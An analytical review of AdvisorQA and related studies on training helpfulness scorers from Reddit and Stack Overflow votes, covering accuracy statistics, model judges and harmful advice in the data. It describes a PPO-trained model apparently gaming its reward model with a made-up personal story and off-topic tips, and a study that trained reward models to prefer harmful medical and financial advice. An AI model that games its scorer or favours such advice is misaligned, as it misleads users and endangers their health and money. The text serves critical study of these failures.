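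Kim and colleagues don't state what relevance values they used, so their NDCG figures can be compared only with each other. They report 0.529 for a random order at k = 5. A random order of five or fewer answers would average at least 0.59 for any non-negative relevance values, so the scorers apparently ranked lists of more than five answers.

### Predicting the votes

Kim and colleagues compared their scorers with four others. BARTScore uses BART, an older language model, to calculate how probable a text is, so it measures plausibility more than helpfulness. ArmoRM and InternLM2 are general-purpose reward models from the leaderboard of RewardBench, a benchmark for such models. GPT-4-Turbo served as a judge without training on the forum's votes. The last two columns below give pairwise accuracy, which is how often a scorer rates a thread's top answer above the second answer and above the last.

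| Scorer | NDCG@2 | NDCG@3 | NDCG@5 | First vs second | First vs last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.433 | 0.498 | 0.529 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| BARTScore | 0.468 | 0.532 | 0.566 | 50.5% | 58.4% |
| ArmoRM | 0.493 | 0.575 | 0.592 | 53.3% | 63.6% |
| InternLM2 | 0.496 | 0.580 | 0.606 | 53.6% | 63.8% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.498 | 0.601 | 0.614 | 54.0% | 66.3% |
| PL(2) | 0.488 | 0.572 | 0.602 | 52.5% | 66.4% |
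| PL(3) | 0.515 | 0.594 | 0.616 | 55.4% | 67.5% |
| PL(4) | 0.520 | 0.605 | 0.630 | 57.1% | 66.8% |
| PL(5) | 0.525 | 0.615 | 0.625 | 57.5% | 66.6% |
| PL(all) | 0.523 | 0.595 | 0.616 | 56.5% | 66.5% |

PL(5) is slightly more accurate than GPT-4-Turbo in every column, which is impressive for a model of its size. If the accuracies come from all 1,000 test threads, each has a margin of error of about three percentage points. The 3.5-point lead on first against second may be real, but the 0.3-point lead on first against last is too small to distinguish from chance. GPT-4-Turbo is also an old model, so the comparison is weak evidence about current judges.

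PL(5)'s accuracy is also low in absolute terms. It picks the more popular of a thread's top two answers 57.5% of the time, where chance is 50%. Some of this error is unavoidable, because both answers are usually decent and votes between them are partly luck. But human raters agreed with the votes on 67% of these pairs and on 83% of the first-against-last pairs, so the text contains more information than the scorer uses.

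The first-against-last result looks especially weak next to SteamSHP-Large, which has about half as many parameters and reached 72% on its own test data, where many comparisons were much closer than 71 votes against less than one. The cause is unclear. Life advice may be harder to predict than advice on baking or engineering, but SteamSHP-Large also learned from more varied data, and the timing rule selected the Reddit pairs in its test.

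### How many answers to learn from

PL(2) ranks the first answer above the second only 52.5% of the time, although it was trained on that comparison. Training on the top three answers raises this to 55.4%, and training on the top five raises it to 57.5%. Kim and colleagues conclude that a variety of answers helps the scorer learn what the forum prefers.

The number and kind of pairs could also explain the difference between PL(2) and PL(5). PL(2) has one pair per thread, or 9,350 in all. A thread with five answers supplies ten pairs to PL(5), so that version may have learned from nearly ten times as many. The extra pairs are also easier to learn from, because an answer with 71 votes probably differs more visibly from one with 13 than from one with 32. Kim and colleagues didn't hold the number of pairs fixed while changing K, so we can't tell whether variety itself helps.

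The values in the last column of the table barely differ. PL(2) learned only from the two best answers in each thread, yet it identifies the worst answer about as well as PL(all), which learned from the whole list. The lower-ranked answers therefore added almost nothing, even on the task where they should have been most useful.

With the full list, every measure falls slightly below PL(5). AdvisorQA attributes this to noise among the lowest-ranked answers, which could dominate training if the model was trained on pairs. A thread with 20 answers contains 190 pairs. Only ten of them are among the top five answers, while 105 are among the bottom fifteen, where a gap of one vote may decide the label. Long threads would also outweigh short ones in the training data, since a thread with five answers supplies just ten pairs.

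The evidence for a decline is weaker than the explanation for it. Accuracy at telling the first-ranked answer from the second drops by only one point, well within the margin of error. All the columns come from the same test threads, so they tend to rise and fall together. PL(4) beats PL(5) on NDCG@5. A safer conclusion is that the benefit of longer lists stops growing at four or five answers.

A later method changes the ranking instead of cutting it. *Self-supervised Attribute-aware Dynamic Preference Ranking Alignment* (2025) introduces SeAdpra, which trains a policy model on answers from question-and-answer communities, with a focus on programming. It orders the answers by a combination of their meaning and popularity, adjusted for their age, and uses the size of the differences between answers as well as their order. AdvisorQA ignores both the timing of answers and the distance between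 them. The paper reports that SeAdpra outperformed both general language models and supervised methods. But it validated SeAdpra with measures it introduced itself, PrefHit and PrefRecall, and programming answers are easier to check than advice about a talkative friend, so it isn't clear that the gain would carry over to LifeProTips.

### Ranking a machine's answer among human ones

Kim and colleagues use PL(5) as their main measure of how helpful a language model's advice is. They use its scores to rank the model's answer from first to fifth alongside the four human answers, then average these ranks across questions.

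The measure passes some basic checks. Llama-7B produced only line breaks when asked how to find a lost cat, and Kim and colleagues report that such failures rank fifth. Larger models generally ranked higher than smaller ones. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 ranked above half of the human answers, which the paper describes as superior performance. How hard this is depends on the thread. In the alarm thread, a model could do it by outranking "you will grow out of it" and "just get up".

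Scorer errors also bring models' average places closer together. If a language model always writes better advice than all four people, but the scorer ranks its answer higher in only 60% of the comparisons, an average of 1.6 human answers will still score higher, and the model's average place will be 2.6. A model that always writes the worst answer would average 3.4 with the same error rate. The best and worst models are then only 0.8 places apart, so a difference of a few tenths between two models could reflect a large difference in their advice. It could equally come from a feature that the scorer rewards, such as length, and testing on more questions would not remove that effect.

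## AdvisorQA: how far the score agrees with people and with GPT-4

To check whether votes track helpfulness, Kim and colleagues recruited ten people with good English through a university's online community. For each of 300 randomly chosen comparisons, the raters read two answers to a question and picked the more helpful one. Their choices matched the votes in 66.7% of the comparisons between a thread's first and second answers, and in 83.3% of those between the first and the last.

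These figures support votes as a rough measure of helpfulness, since guessing on 300 pairs would rarely match the votes more than 56% of the time. But some of the agreement may come from shared preferences that have little to do with helpfulness, such as for long answers. The paper doesn't report how often the raters picked the longer answer.

### How close the scorers come to the raters

One way to compare the scorers is to ask how far each one moves from chance toward the raters' figure:

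share of the gap closed = (scorer's accuracy − 50) / (raters' accuracy − 50)

| | First vs second | First vs last |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| PL(5), the learned score | 57.5% | 66.6% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 54.0% | 66.3% |
| Gap closed by PL(5) | 45% | 50% |
| Gap closed by GPT-4-Turbo | 24% | 49% |

PL(5) learned from thousands of threads of votes and the raters had no such training, so a better scorer could exceed the raters' accuracy by learning tastes that only LifeProTips readers have. Comparing the raters with GPT-4-Turbo is fairer, because neither was trained on these votes. On the harder task, GPT-4-Turbo got less than a quarter of the way to the raters' accuracy.

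All of these figures come from samples, so the differences between them have margins of error. The raters lead PL(5) by 9.2 points on first against second and by 16.7 points on first against last. If the raters judged 300 pairs of each kind and each scorer was tested on 1,000, the margins are about 6 and 5 points. AdvisorQA doesn't make clear whether the 300 comparisons cover each kind or both together. With 150 of each kind, the margins grow to about 8 and 7 points, so the raters' lead probably holds either way.

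PL(5)'s 3.5-point lead over GPT-4-Turbo is less secure. Both scorers judged the same threads, so the lead's margin of error depends on how often they disagreed. It is 3.4 points if they disagreed on 30% of the pairs and 4.4 points if they disagreed on half. The shares of the gap are even less certain. With 300 rated pairs, PL(5)'s 45% share could be anywhere from about 20% to 70%.

### The vote ratio

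Kim and colleagues also argue that votes are a good proxy for helpfulness because the top two answers in a thread average 71 and 32 votes, a ratio they consider similar to the raters' 67%. The first answer's share of those votes is 71 / (71 + 32), or 69%, which looks close.

But the 67% is a share of pairs, each counted once, while the 69% comes from average votes, which a few huge threads can dominate. Suppose the top two answers have 10 and 9 votes in each of nine threads, and 620 and 240 in a tenth. The averages are again 71 and 32, although the votes in nine of the ten threads were nearly even. Even within a single thread, the top answer's share of the votes isn't the share of people who prefer it, because readers don't choose between the two answers.

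The argument also fails when the first answer is compared with the last. The last answer averages 0.5 votes, so the first has over 99% of their combined votes, yet the raters preferred the first answer only 83% of the time. The match at 67% therefore looks like a coincidence.

The raters' 67% agreement with the forum's order has at least two possible explanations. The raters might all agree with one another and reject that order in a third of the pairs, which would mean that the votes are often wrong. Or people might split two to one on every pair, with the majority always siding with the votes. The votes would then be an excellent guide to what most people prefer, but no scorer could predict a single rater's choice more than 67% of the time. Having several raters judge each pair would distinguish these cases, but AdvisorQA does not report how often its raters agreed with one another.

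### Where GPT-4 and the learned score disagree

GPT-4-Turbo and PL(5) are about equally good at telling the top-ranked answer from the bottom-ranked one, but they may do so for different reasons. To test this, Kim and colleagues took 300 test comparisons in which the two scorers picked different answers and used the votes to determine which scorer was right. Raters then chose one of seven values as the reason the winning answer was better.

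| Value | When to choose it | Scorer it went with |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The losing answer is irrelevant to the question | Neither in particular |
| Actionability and practicality | The winner is more realistic to carry out | PL(5) |
| Empathy and sensitivity | The winner sympathizes deeply with the asker | PL(5) |
| Creativity | The winner is more creative and unusual | PL(5) |
| Readability and clarity | The winner is easier to understand | GPT-4-Turbo |
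| Constructiveness | The winner is more comprehensive, for example with pros and cons | GPT-4-Turbo |
| Ethics | The winner is more ethical | GPT-4-Turbo |

Kim and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 prioritizes complete and safe advice, while PL(5) has learned the forum's preference for empathetic, practical and creative advice. This is plausible, but the study's design can't establish it.

The study can't separate one scorer's strengths from the other's weaknesses, because when two scorers disagree about a pair, exactly one of them is right. Of these pairs, the ones GPT-4-Turbo got right are the ones PL(5) got wrong. If the winners in those pairs tend to be more ethical, GPT-4-Turbo may favor ethical answers, or PL(5) may give ethics no weight while GPT-4-Turbo picks the winners for some other reason.

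The raters also explained why the winner was better, which may not be why the scorer ranked it higher. If an answer was both kinder and longer than its rival, PL(5) may have scored it higher because of its length, which raters couldn't choose as a reason because it isn't among the seven values. A smaller problem is that the raters may have known which scorer had picked the winner, since the paper's screenshot of the rating tool shows a menu set to "Reward Model preferred cases".

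Still, the two groups of cases differed, and chance alone would tend to make them look similar. The study is reasonable evidence that the two scorers make different mistakes, but weaker evidence about which qualities each one scores highly.

### Measuring the factors in every pair

A better method is to measure each quality in all the pairs, whichever answer won. Oh, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment*, did this with answers from r/AskAcademia, a Reddit forum about academic life, using data from SHP-2. They gave each factor a score:

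factor score = (C − D) / (C + D + T)

Here C is the number of pairs in which the preferred answer has more of the factor, D is the number in which it has less, and T is the number of ties. The score runs from −1 to 1. A score of 0.151 for length means the longer answer was preferred in about 57.5% of pairs.

AdvisorQA calculates these scores for the forum's votes, which it treats as human preferences, and for several language models in two roles. As a judge, each model picked the better of two forum answers. As a writer, it produced five answers meant to deserve scores from 1 to 5, and the answer meant to score higher in each pair counted as preferred.

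| Factor | Votes | GPT-4o as judge | GPT-4o as writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the core question | 0.248 | 0.190 | 0.552 |
| Share of facts that add helpful information | 0.193 | 0.095 | 0.899 |
| Number of facts | 0.162 | 0.081 | 0.857 |
| Length | 0.151 | 0.072 | 0.964 |
| Coherence | 0.113 | 0.068 | 0.732 |
| Share of possibly misleading facts | 0.089 | 0.036 | −0.131 |
| Fluency | 0.088 | 0.060 | 0.095 |
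| Off-topic content | 0.002 | 0.033 | 0.034 |
| Hallucination | −0.074 | −0.060 | −0.212 |

No single factor explains much of the voting. The strongest is whether the answer addresses the core question, with a score of only 0.248. The positive score for misleading facts is less alarming than it looks, because the measure also counts medical, legal and financial advice and assumptions about the asker. GPT-4o did the measuring, and in a check it was right about only 70% of individual facts.

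GPT-4o, used as a judge, ranks the nine factors in almost the same order as the votes. It matches them on 35 of the 36 pairs of factors, all except misleading facts and fluency, which are nearly tied in the votes. Kendall's correlation is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total, which gives (35 − 1)/36, or 0.944.

When GPT-4o wrote advice, its instructions described a helpful response as concise. Yet its higher-scoring answer was the longer one in about 98% of pairs, and its correlation with the votes fell to 0.556. A model can therefore judge advice by roughly the forum's priorities without following them when it writes its own.

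This seems to conflict with AdvisorQA, where GPT-4 and the vote-trained scorer appeared to give weight to different qualities. The results probably differ partly because Oh and colleagues didn't measure empathy, creativity or ethics, which are among the qualities on which AdvisorQA's scorers differed. AdvisorQA also examined only disagreements, which makes any difference seem larger. And people asking about academic life may care more about information than people asking how to handle a talkative friend.

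Similar priorities don't guarantee similar choices, either. GPT-4o agreed with 81.9% of the votes on r/AskAcademia. That is much higher than GPT-4-Turbo's results on AdvisorQA, but it needs caution because five other models of very different ability all scored between 84.4% and 84.6%. On a summarization task, the same five ranged from 52% to 72%. Some feature of the test, such as the preferred answer usually coming first, would explain the near-identical scores better than equal skill.

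### Testing a policy model with its own reward model

As a more practical test of the votes, Kim and colleagues checked whether training on them leads to better advice. They started from SFT versions of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B and trained each further, either with PPO on PL(5) scores or with DPO on the vote rankings of five answers. They collected 100 responses to test questions and had GPT-4-Turbo and human raters compare the trained models' answers with the SFT models'. Advice improved overall by every measure, but the judges disagreed about which method had helped more.

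| Judge | Method with the larger gain over SFT |
|---|---|
| PL(5) | PPO |
| GPT-4-Turbo | DPO, clearly |
| Human raters | About equal |

The PL(5) scores deserve the least weight, since PPO trained on them. Suppose an answer's score is its true helpfulness plus an independent error with the same variance. If PPO finds answers that score 2 points higher, on average 1 point is real improvement and 1 point is error. A DPO model that gained 1.2 points of real helpfulness and only 0.2 points of error would score 1.4 points higher, so it would appear worse than the PPO model although its advice was better.

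A judge with unrelated errors would measure gains of about 1 and 1.2 instead. Short of asking people, one could partly fix this by training a second scorer on different threads and using it only for evaluation. That would remove some of PL(5)'s accidental errors, but not errors in the votes themselves, because both scorers would learn those. DPO has this problem too, since it learned from the same votes.

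One of the paper's examples suggests what PPO may have exploited. Someone asks how to stop looking at their phone so much, and the PPO model advises them to meet new people, visit a coffee shop, and practice mindfulness and gratitude. None of the four tips, as printed, mentions the phone. The answer also claims that its author went a year without social media, and it ends with "Best of luck to you, my friend." Kim and colleagues use the example to show that PPO leads to more empathetic advice. The answer is friendly, but the personal experience is made up and the advice is mostly off topic. Forum members who tell a true story may earn votes for it, and PL(5) can't check whether a story is true.

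The DPO model's answer is a list of seven tips with headings, such as setting specific times to check the phone and using apps that limit screen time. It is rather bland, but it answers the question.

The paper also uses BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, to measure how much each answer's wording overlaps with the human answers to the same question. For Llama, the overlap is 0.22 with PPO and 0.30 with DPO. The paper presents PPO's lower figure as a sign of diversity. It may also mean that PPO had moved away from the kind of text on which PL(5) learned to score, which would make PL(5)'s scores less reliable.

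Kim and colleagues attribute GPT-4-Turbo's preference for DPO to ethics, since the PPO models had become less safe. Presentation could also explain the preference. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of model judges in medicine, reports that these judges often confuse surface features with the quality of the content, so they might rate a tidy list with headings too highly. The comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

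The human result is the best evidence that training on votes improved the advice, but it can't show which method is better. If each win rate comes from 100 comparisons, its margin of error is about 10 points, and the margin for the difference between two win rates is about 14. A real 10-point difference between the methods could therefore go undetected. The paper also doesn't control for the length of the answers.

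### Newer judges and professional counselors

Researchers have since compared newer model judges with people on personal questions. The most detailed studies concern mental health. *CounselBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) took 100 questions from CounselChat, a public forum where licensed therapists answer questions about matters such as depression, parenting and relationships. Each question had four answers, from GPT-4, Llama 3.3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the therapist whose answer had the most votes. The study recruited 100 mental health professionals, and five of them rated each answer without knowing who wrote it.

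This design measures agreement among the raters, which AdvisorQA does not. On overall quality, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.82, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On a scale from 1 to 5, the professionals' average ratings were 4.29 for Llama 3.3, 3.28 for GPT-4, 3.26 for Gemini and 2.60 for the top-voted therapists. So an answer on this forum could win the most votes and still seem mediocre to other professionals.

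Nine language models, including GPT-5, then rated the same answers by the same criteria, and most gave higher scores than the professionals did. They often rated model-written answers as perfectly or almost perfectly accurate, and all nine gave every source the lowest toxicity rating, even where professionals had marked harmful or inappropriate text. Raising every answer's score equally wouldn't change the ranking, but a model that never detects harmful text can't rank the answers correctly.

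Li and colleagues also report that the judges ranked the models differently from the professionals. Their main example is that every judge put Gemini above GPT-4. But the professionals' averages for those two were 3.26 and 3.28, nearly a tie, so this example is weak evidence that the judges judged badly.

In the second, more informative experiment, ten professionals wrote 120 questions designed to provoke six specific failures, such as recommending a medication, speculating about symptoms or sounding apathetic. Nine models answered them, and five other professionals marked whether each of the 1,080 answers contained the failure its question was meant to provoke. Eight model judges then did the same task, with definitions and an example of each failure.

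The judges' accuracy ranged from 63% to 74%, but a judge that always answered "no failure" would be right about 74% of the time, because the published failure rates average about 26%. The F1 score is more informative here. It combines the share of flagged answers that are real failures with the share of real failures that the judge flags, and a perfect score is 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best with 0.50, while GPT-5 and the older GPT-4.1 both got 0.49. Flagging every answer would give about 0.42.

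Some of this disagreement reflects professional standards. The professionals counted suggesting a specific therapy technique as a failure because they think such techniques need tailoring and supervision, but the person asking might have found the suggestion helpful. AdvisorQA's raters were lay people judging everyday tips, so a judge that does badly on CounselBench could still agree with them. The study doesn't show how the newest models would do, since GPT-5 is no longer current.

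A judge's reliability also depends on what it rates. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) compared four judges (GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) with three experts who had psychiatric training. Each judge and expert rated ten answers to each of 1,000 messages from people seeking support, on seven attributes. A human wrote one of the ten answers, and language models wrote the other nine.

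The researchers averaged the ratings for each source of answers and compared the judges' averages with the experts' in two ways. Consistency measures whether judges and experts rank the sources in the same order, and absolute agreement also requires the same scores. A judge that gives 4 and 5 where the experts give 3 and 4 is perfectly consistent but too generous. The judges were too generous. They were reliable on guidance and informativeness, less precise on empathy, and partly unreliable on safety and relevance.

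These results are based on averages over 1,000 conversations, so they apply to choosing between chatbots, not to judging a single answer. They are also less precise than 70,000 ratings per judge might suggest, because each correlation is based on only nine sources of answers. Some confidence intervals are 0.79 wide, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1. The wording of the task also matters. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) cites an earlier mental health study in which judges and people hardly agreed, and suggests that a ten-point scale and overly broad criteria may have caused this.

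The weakness on empathy fits AdvisorQA, where empathy was one of the values associated with the learned score and not with GPT-4-Turbo. The weakness on safety fits less well, because ethics seemed to be one of GPT-4-Turbo's strengths. The tasks may differ in difficulty. It is harder to notice that a kind, fluent answer to a depressed person shouldn't have named a drug than to tell an honest tip from a dishonest one when the two are side by side.

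## Harmful advice in the training data

A tenant on UnethicalLifeProTips had a landlord who kept walking in without the 24 hours' notice the lease required. One reply suggested balancing a cheap, fragile antique right by the door. Once the landlord had smashed it, the reply said, the tenant should cry, ask for a month's free rent and, ideally, claim that the dust inside was a relative's ashes.

The trick might work, so readers who vote for useful tips have a reason to vote for it. It would harm the landlord, who has no say in the thread. *LifeTox* (2023), a dataset of advice from UnethicalLifeProTips and LifeProTips, prints the exchange along with both forums' rules. UnethicalLifeProTips requires tips to be unethical and to benefit the person using them, but forbids tips about rape, murder or suicide. LifeProTips bans unethical and illegal tips.

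Voters can also approve harmful advice without noticing the harm. Fischer, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, examined 1,429 Stack Overflow answers containing Java security code and found that 644 were insecure. Some of these fixed a connection error by switching off the check that a server is genuine. This removes the error at once but puts the program's users in danger without any visible sign.

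The insecure answers had an average score of 14, against 5 for the secure ones, but a test based on ranks found no significant difference (p = 0.97). A few very popular insecure answers probably account for the gap in averages. Insecure answers were also slightly older on average, so they had more time to collect votes. The safer conclusion is that voters favored neither secure nor insecure code.

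Health advice has a similar problem. *Quality Assessment of Hypertension Treatment–Related Information on WeChat* found no significant correlation between the likes an article received on the Chinese messaging app and its score on a standard quality scale. *Quality and Misinformation About Health Conditions in Online Peer Support Groups* correctly notes that Reddit's voting system lets readers promote good advice and demote poor advice, but this doesn't show how often they do so.

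### What the mixture teaches the scorer

AdvisorQA deliberately includes 1,350 training threads from UnethicalLifeProTips, 14% of the total. The other 8,000 come from LifeProTips. Kim and colleagues had found that models pick up unsafe advice more easily than safe advice, and they wanted other researchers to work on training helpful models despite the unsafe advice in the data.

The helpfulness score is trained only on comparisons within a thread. If moderators enforce the rules, the answers are all ethical in a LifeProTips thread and all unethical in an UnethicalLifeProTips thread. An unethical tip for a dispute over a lease, for example, is compared with other unethical tips, not with a suggestion to send a polite letter quoting the lease. The votes therefore contain almost no information about whether an ethical answer is better than an unethical one. Dropping the UnethicalLifeProTips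 threads wouldn't add that comparison, because LifeProTips removes unethical answers.

### A separate score for harmlessness

Kim and colleagues measure safety with a classifier trained on LifeTox, a dataset the same team had built earlier. Given a question and an answer, the classifier labels the answer safe or unsafe. A model's harmlessness score is the fraction of its answers labeled safe.

LifeTox contains 66,260 answers from LifeProTips, all labeled safe, and 21,250 from UnethicalLifeProTips, all labeled unsafe. The labels depend only on which forum an answer came from. As a check, three paid raters judged each of 100 samples, and 87% of their judgments matched the labels.

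Some answers look harmless unless they are read with the question. One LifeTox answer says that Walmart staff would copy any key, which is a problem only because the question asks how to copy a key marked "do not duplicate". GPT-3.5 often missed such cases.

The classifier may have learned to recognize which forum an answer came from instead of whether it is harmful. Its smallest version scored 96.5 out of 100 on new LifeTox examples, using the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe answers, but averaged 62.6 on three outside tests of machine-written answers. It also matched the forum labels more often than the human raters did, which suggests that it uses clues people wouldn't count as harm. Length could be one of them, since the unsafe answers average 36 words and the safe ones 56.

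All the models in AdvisorQA answer the same questions, so differences between their scores could come from the style of their answers but not from the questions. *LifeTox* warns against deploying its classifier alone or using it as the only reward in training.

### Harmlessness as the harmful share rises

Kim and colleagues trained Llama-7B on mixtures with different shares of harmful advice. Before this training, its harmlessness score was 0.78.

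| Harmful share of training data | SFT | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| 5% | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| 10% | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| 14% | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

All three methods improve on the original model when the training data contains no harmful advice, but fall below it when the data contains 14% harmful advice. The SFT model's share of unsafe answers rises from 13% to 34%. This supports the claim that models learn unsafe advice easily, as long as the classifier is detecting unsafe advice and not just the brisk style of UnethicalLifeProTips.

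The same doubt applies to the improvement at 0%. Llama-7B was the safest model in the study before any forum training. Training on LifeProTips may have made its advice even safer, or made it sound more like the comments that LifeTox labels safe.

### Why PPO and DPO moved apart

At every share, DPO raises the SFT model's harmlessness score and PPO lowers it. Kim and colleagues attribute the decline under PPO to the helpfulness score, which does not discourage harmful answers, especially when the SFT model already produces them.

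They describe helpfulness and harmlessness as independent. If that were strictly true, improving one should barely change the other. But PPO lowered harmlessness in all four mixtures, by 0.03 to 0.08, so the helpfulness score may slightly favor what the classifier flags. The smallest drops could be due to chance.

Their explanation is that DPO follows the training data, so it should make a model safer whenever the model writes harmful advice more often than the data contains it. The results in the table fit this explanation. The classifier flagged 13%, 16%, 25% and 34% of the SFT models' answers, always more than the harmful share of the mixture, and DPO improved all four models.

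But this also means that the experiment didn't include a case where DPO should make the model less safe. One could test this by training an SFT model on LifeProTips alone, which gives unsafe answers 13% of the time by this measure, and then applying DPO with a mixture in which 40% of threads are harmful. If the account is right, the model should become less safe, though this isn't certain because both the preferred and rejected answers in an UnethicalLifeProTips thread are unethical.

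A second experiment could separate the effects of the training method from those of the preference source, since only PPO used the helpfulness score. A developer could have the SFT model write several answers to each question, rank them with the helpfulness score, and train on those rankings with DPO. If harmlessness fell, the score would be the likely cause. If it rose, the training method would probably explain more of the difference.

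### Reward models trained to prefer harmful advice

AdvisorQA's mixture doesn't teach the reward model to prefer harmful answers to sound ones. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, tested what happens when every label ranks a harmful answer above a sound one. They were looking for emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of harmful behavior makes it behave badly elsewhere. Earlier work had found this in language models that write text, but not in reward models.

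Researchers further trained two open reward models, built on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, each on 1,000 pairs of answers giving medical or financial advice. In every pair, the harmful answer was labeled as the preferred one. In one example, a two-year-old has had a first seizure with a fever. The harmful answer says an emergency visit is usually unnecessary, and the sound answer says she needs to see a medical professional that day.

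A language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, wrote the pairs of harmful and sound answers. It wrote the questions and harmful answers first and the sound answers in a separate pass, so that the two wouldn't read like deliberate opposites. The questions don't include a plan or belief, so the harmful answer can't score higher by agreeing with the user. Half of the harmful answers recommend something dangerous, and half discourage something necessary. The two answers in each pair are similar in length and amount of hedging.

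Puri and Prakash tested the results on 799 new answer pairs written by a different model, Claude Opus 4.8. The table shows how often the Llama reward model scored the harmful answer higher. The politeness control was trained on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the more polite one counted as preferred.

| Test topic | Before training | Politeness control | Harmful medical pairs | Harmful financial pairs |
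|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0% | 22% | 99% | 97% |
| Financial | 0% | 3% | 83% | 100% |
| Career | 0% | 9% | 86% | 98% |
| Legal | 0% | 13% | 97% | 100% |
| Home and DIY safety | 0% | 11% | 100% | 100% |
| Relationships | 0% | 2% | 55% | 90% |
| Sports | 0% | 10% | 95% | 98% |
| Technology and security | 0% | 6% | 86% | 98% |

Across the seven topics outside its training data, the model trained on medical pairs scored the harmful answer higher 86% of the time. The model trained on financial pairs did so 97% of the time, although another table in the paper gives 95%. The Qwen model gave similar results. The control averaged 10%, so further training alone does some damage, but far less. The control's politer answers were also longer and less specific, so the comparison is imperfect.

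The effect weakened outside ordinary advice. On eight open-ended questions, such as what to do when bored or what one would do as ruler of the world, the Llama model scored the harmful answer higher 17% of the time after medical training and 37% after financial training. Its score on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, fell by only about 5 points overall and 7 to 11 points on the safety part. The model seems to have learned to prefer plausible bad advice, not harm in general. A developer who relied on the benchmark's overall score could easily miss this preference.

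Puri and Prakash also trained ordinary language models on the same pairs and measured how often the models gave the harmful answer a higher probability per token.

| Starting model | Language model before training | After SFT | After DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 54–56% | 67–71% | 88–98% |
| Qwen3-8B | 23% | 46–47% | 30–31% | 92–96% |

They conclude that reward models are more vulnerable than language models. The results clearly point that way, but the columns don't measure quite the same thing. A reward model's score rates the answer, while a language model's probability also depends on how ordinary the wording is. The SFT models' written responses to the open-ended questions were misaligned 1.2% to 8% of the time. The DPO models gave no misaligned answers in 800 responses, even though DPO had shifted the probabilities.

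### How the preference flips

A reward model's scoring layer is a list of numbers as long as the last token's hidden state, so one can picture both as arrows:

score = length of hidden state × length of scoring layer × cosine of the angle between them

The score is positive when the angle is below 90° and negative when it is above. The lengths barely changed in the Llama model, so the angles explain almost all of the change in score.

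| Llama reward model | Angle for sound answers | Angle for harmful answers | Sound score minus harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.9° | 92.8° | 37.1 |
| Politeness control | 89.9° | 91.1° | 3.0 |
| Harmful medical pairs | 90.0° | 89.0° | −2.6 |
| Harmful financial pairs | 90.3° | 88.9° | −3.6 |

Puri and Prakash propose that further training changes the hidden states in two steps. It first moves the states for sound and harmful answers closer together, whatever the training pairs are about, as also happens in the politeness control. Training on harmful pairs then rotates the states slightly, so that harmful answers end up about one degree closer to the scoring layer than sound ones.

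The timing supports this order because most of the squeeze had happened after 10 of the 63 training steps on medical pairs, when the Llama model scored the harmful answer higher only 8% of the time. Puri and Prakash acknowledge that they haven't shown the squeeze to be necessary, and DPO moved the Llama language model toward harmful answers while pushing the two kinds of hidden state further apart. They suggest repeating the training with a penalty that preserves the original score gaps, to test whether the preference can still flip.

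### What this means for scores trained on votes

Puri and Prakash's preference pairs weren't labeled by community votes. Every label favored the harmful answer, whereas real votes are mixed. Votes on Stack Overflow showed no consistent preference for insecure code, and inconsistent labels would partly cancel out. Puri and Prakash didn't vary the share of harmful labels, so their results can't show what share of votes would have to favor harmful answers to produce the same effect. They also started from reward models that were already trained, while AdvisorQA trained its scorer from a general language model.

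The result matters for a forum whose voters consistently favor bad advice on one subject. A reward model trained on those votes could also favor bad advice on subjects where the votes were sound, so testing it only on the suspect subject wouldn't be enough.

It is less certain that such a scorer would corrupt a policy model, because Puri and Prakash didn't train one. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) provides some evidence that it would. Reinforcement learning with graders designed to reward incorrect answers made OpenAI's o3-mini more broadly misaligned, especially a version trained without safety data. But those graders, again, encouraged bad answers much more strongly than a forum's votes would.

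### Filtering the data or adding a second score

The evidence for filtering is stronger. AdvisorQA labels each piece of training advice as safe or unsafe, so developers can leave out the unsafe advice. Cutting harmful advice from 14% of the training data to none raised harmlessness by 0.21 for SFT, 0.17 for DPO and 0.20 for PPO. Kim and colleagues report that the SFT model remained about as helpful. The filter has to be thorough, though, because the PPO model's harmlessness fell below the original model's 0.78 with only 5% harmful advice left.

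These gains are probably smaller than they look, because the classifier learned what counts as unsafe from UnethicalLifeProTips, which the filter removes. Filtering by forum also can't catch an honest but dangerous answer about medication on LifeProTips, or insecure code that nobody has flagged.

A second score could catch some of that harm and penalize unsafe answers during PPO training, which the votes don't do. Kim and colleagues recommend using several safety measures in training, but they used LifeTox only for evaluation, so AdvisorQA provides no evidence that this works. The classifier's results on outside tests call for caution, because PPO could exploit its mistakes as well as those in the helpfulness score.

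## Axiomatic preference models and LitBench: small scorers against larger judges

AdvisorQA's PL(5) was slightly better than the far larger GPT-4-Turbo at predicting votes from the forum PL(5) was trained on. A harder test is to have people from outside the forum compare machine-written answers and see which scorer agrees with them more often.

Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023) ran such a test at Microsoft Research in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*. Their scorer has about 220 million parameters, less than a sixth as many as PL(5). They trained it on votes on 905,000 Stack Exchange questions and on answer pairs they constructed to fill gaps in the votes. For example, most forum answers are on topic, so a scorer trained only on votes has little chance to learn that off-topic answers are bad.

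### Building pairs from principles

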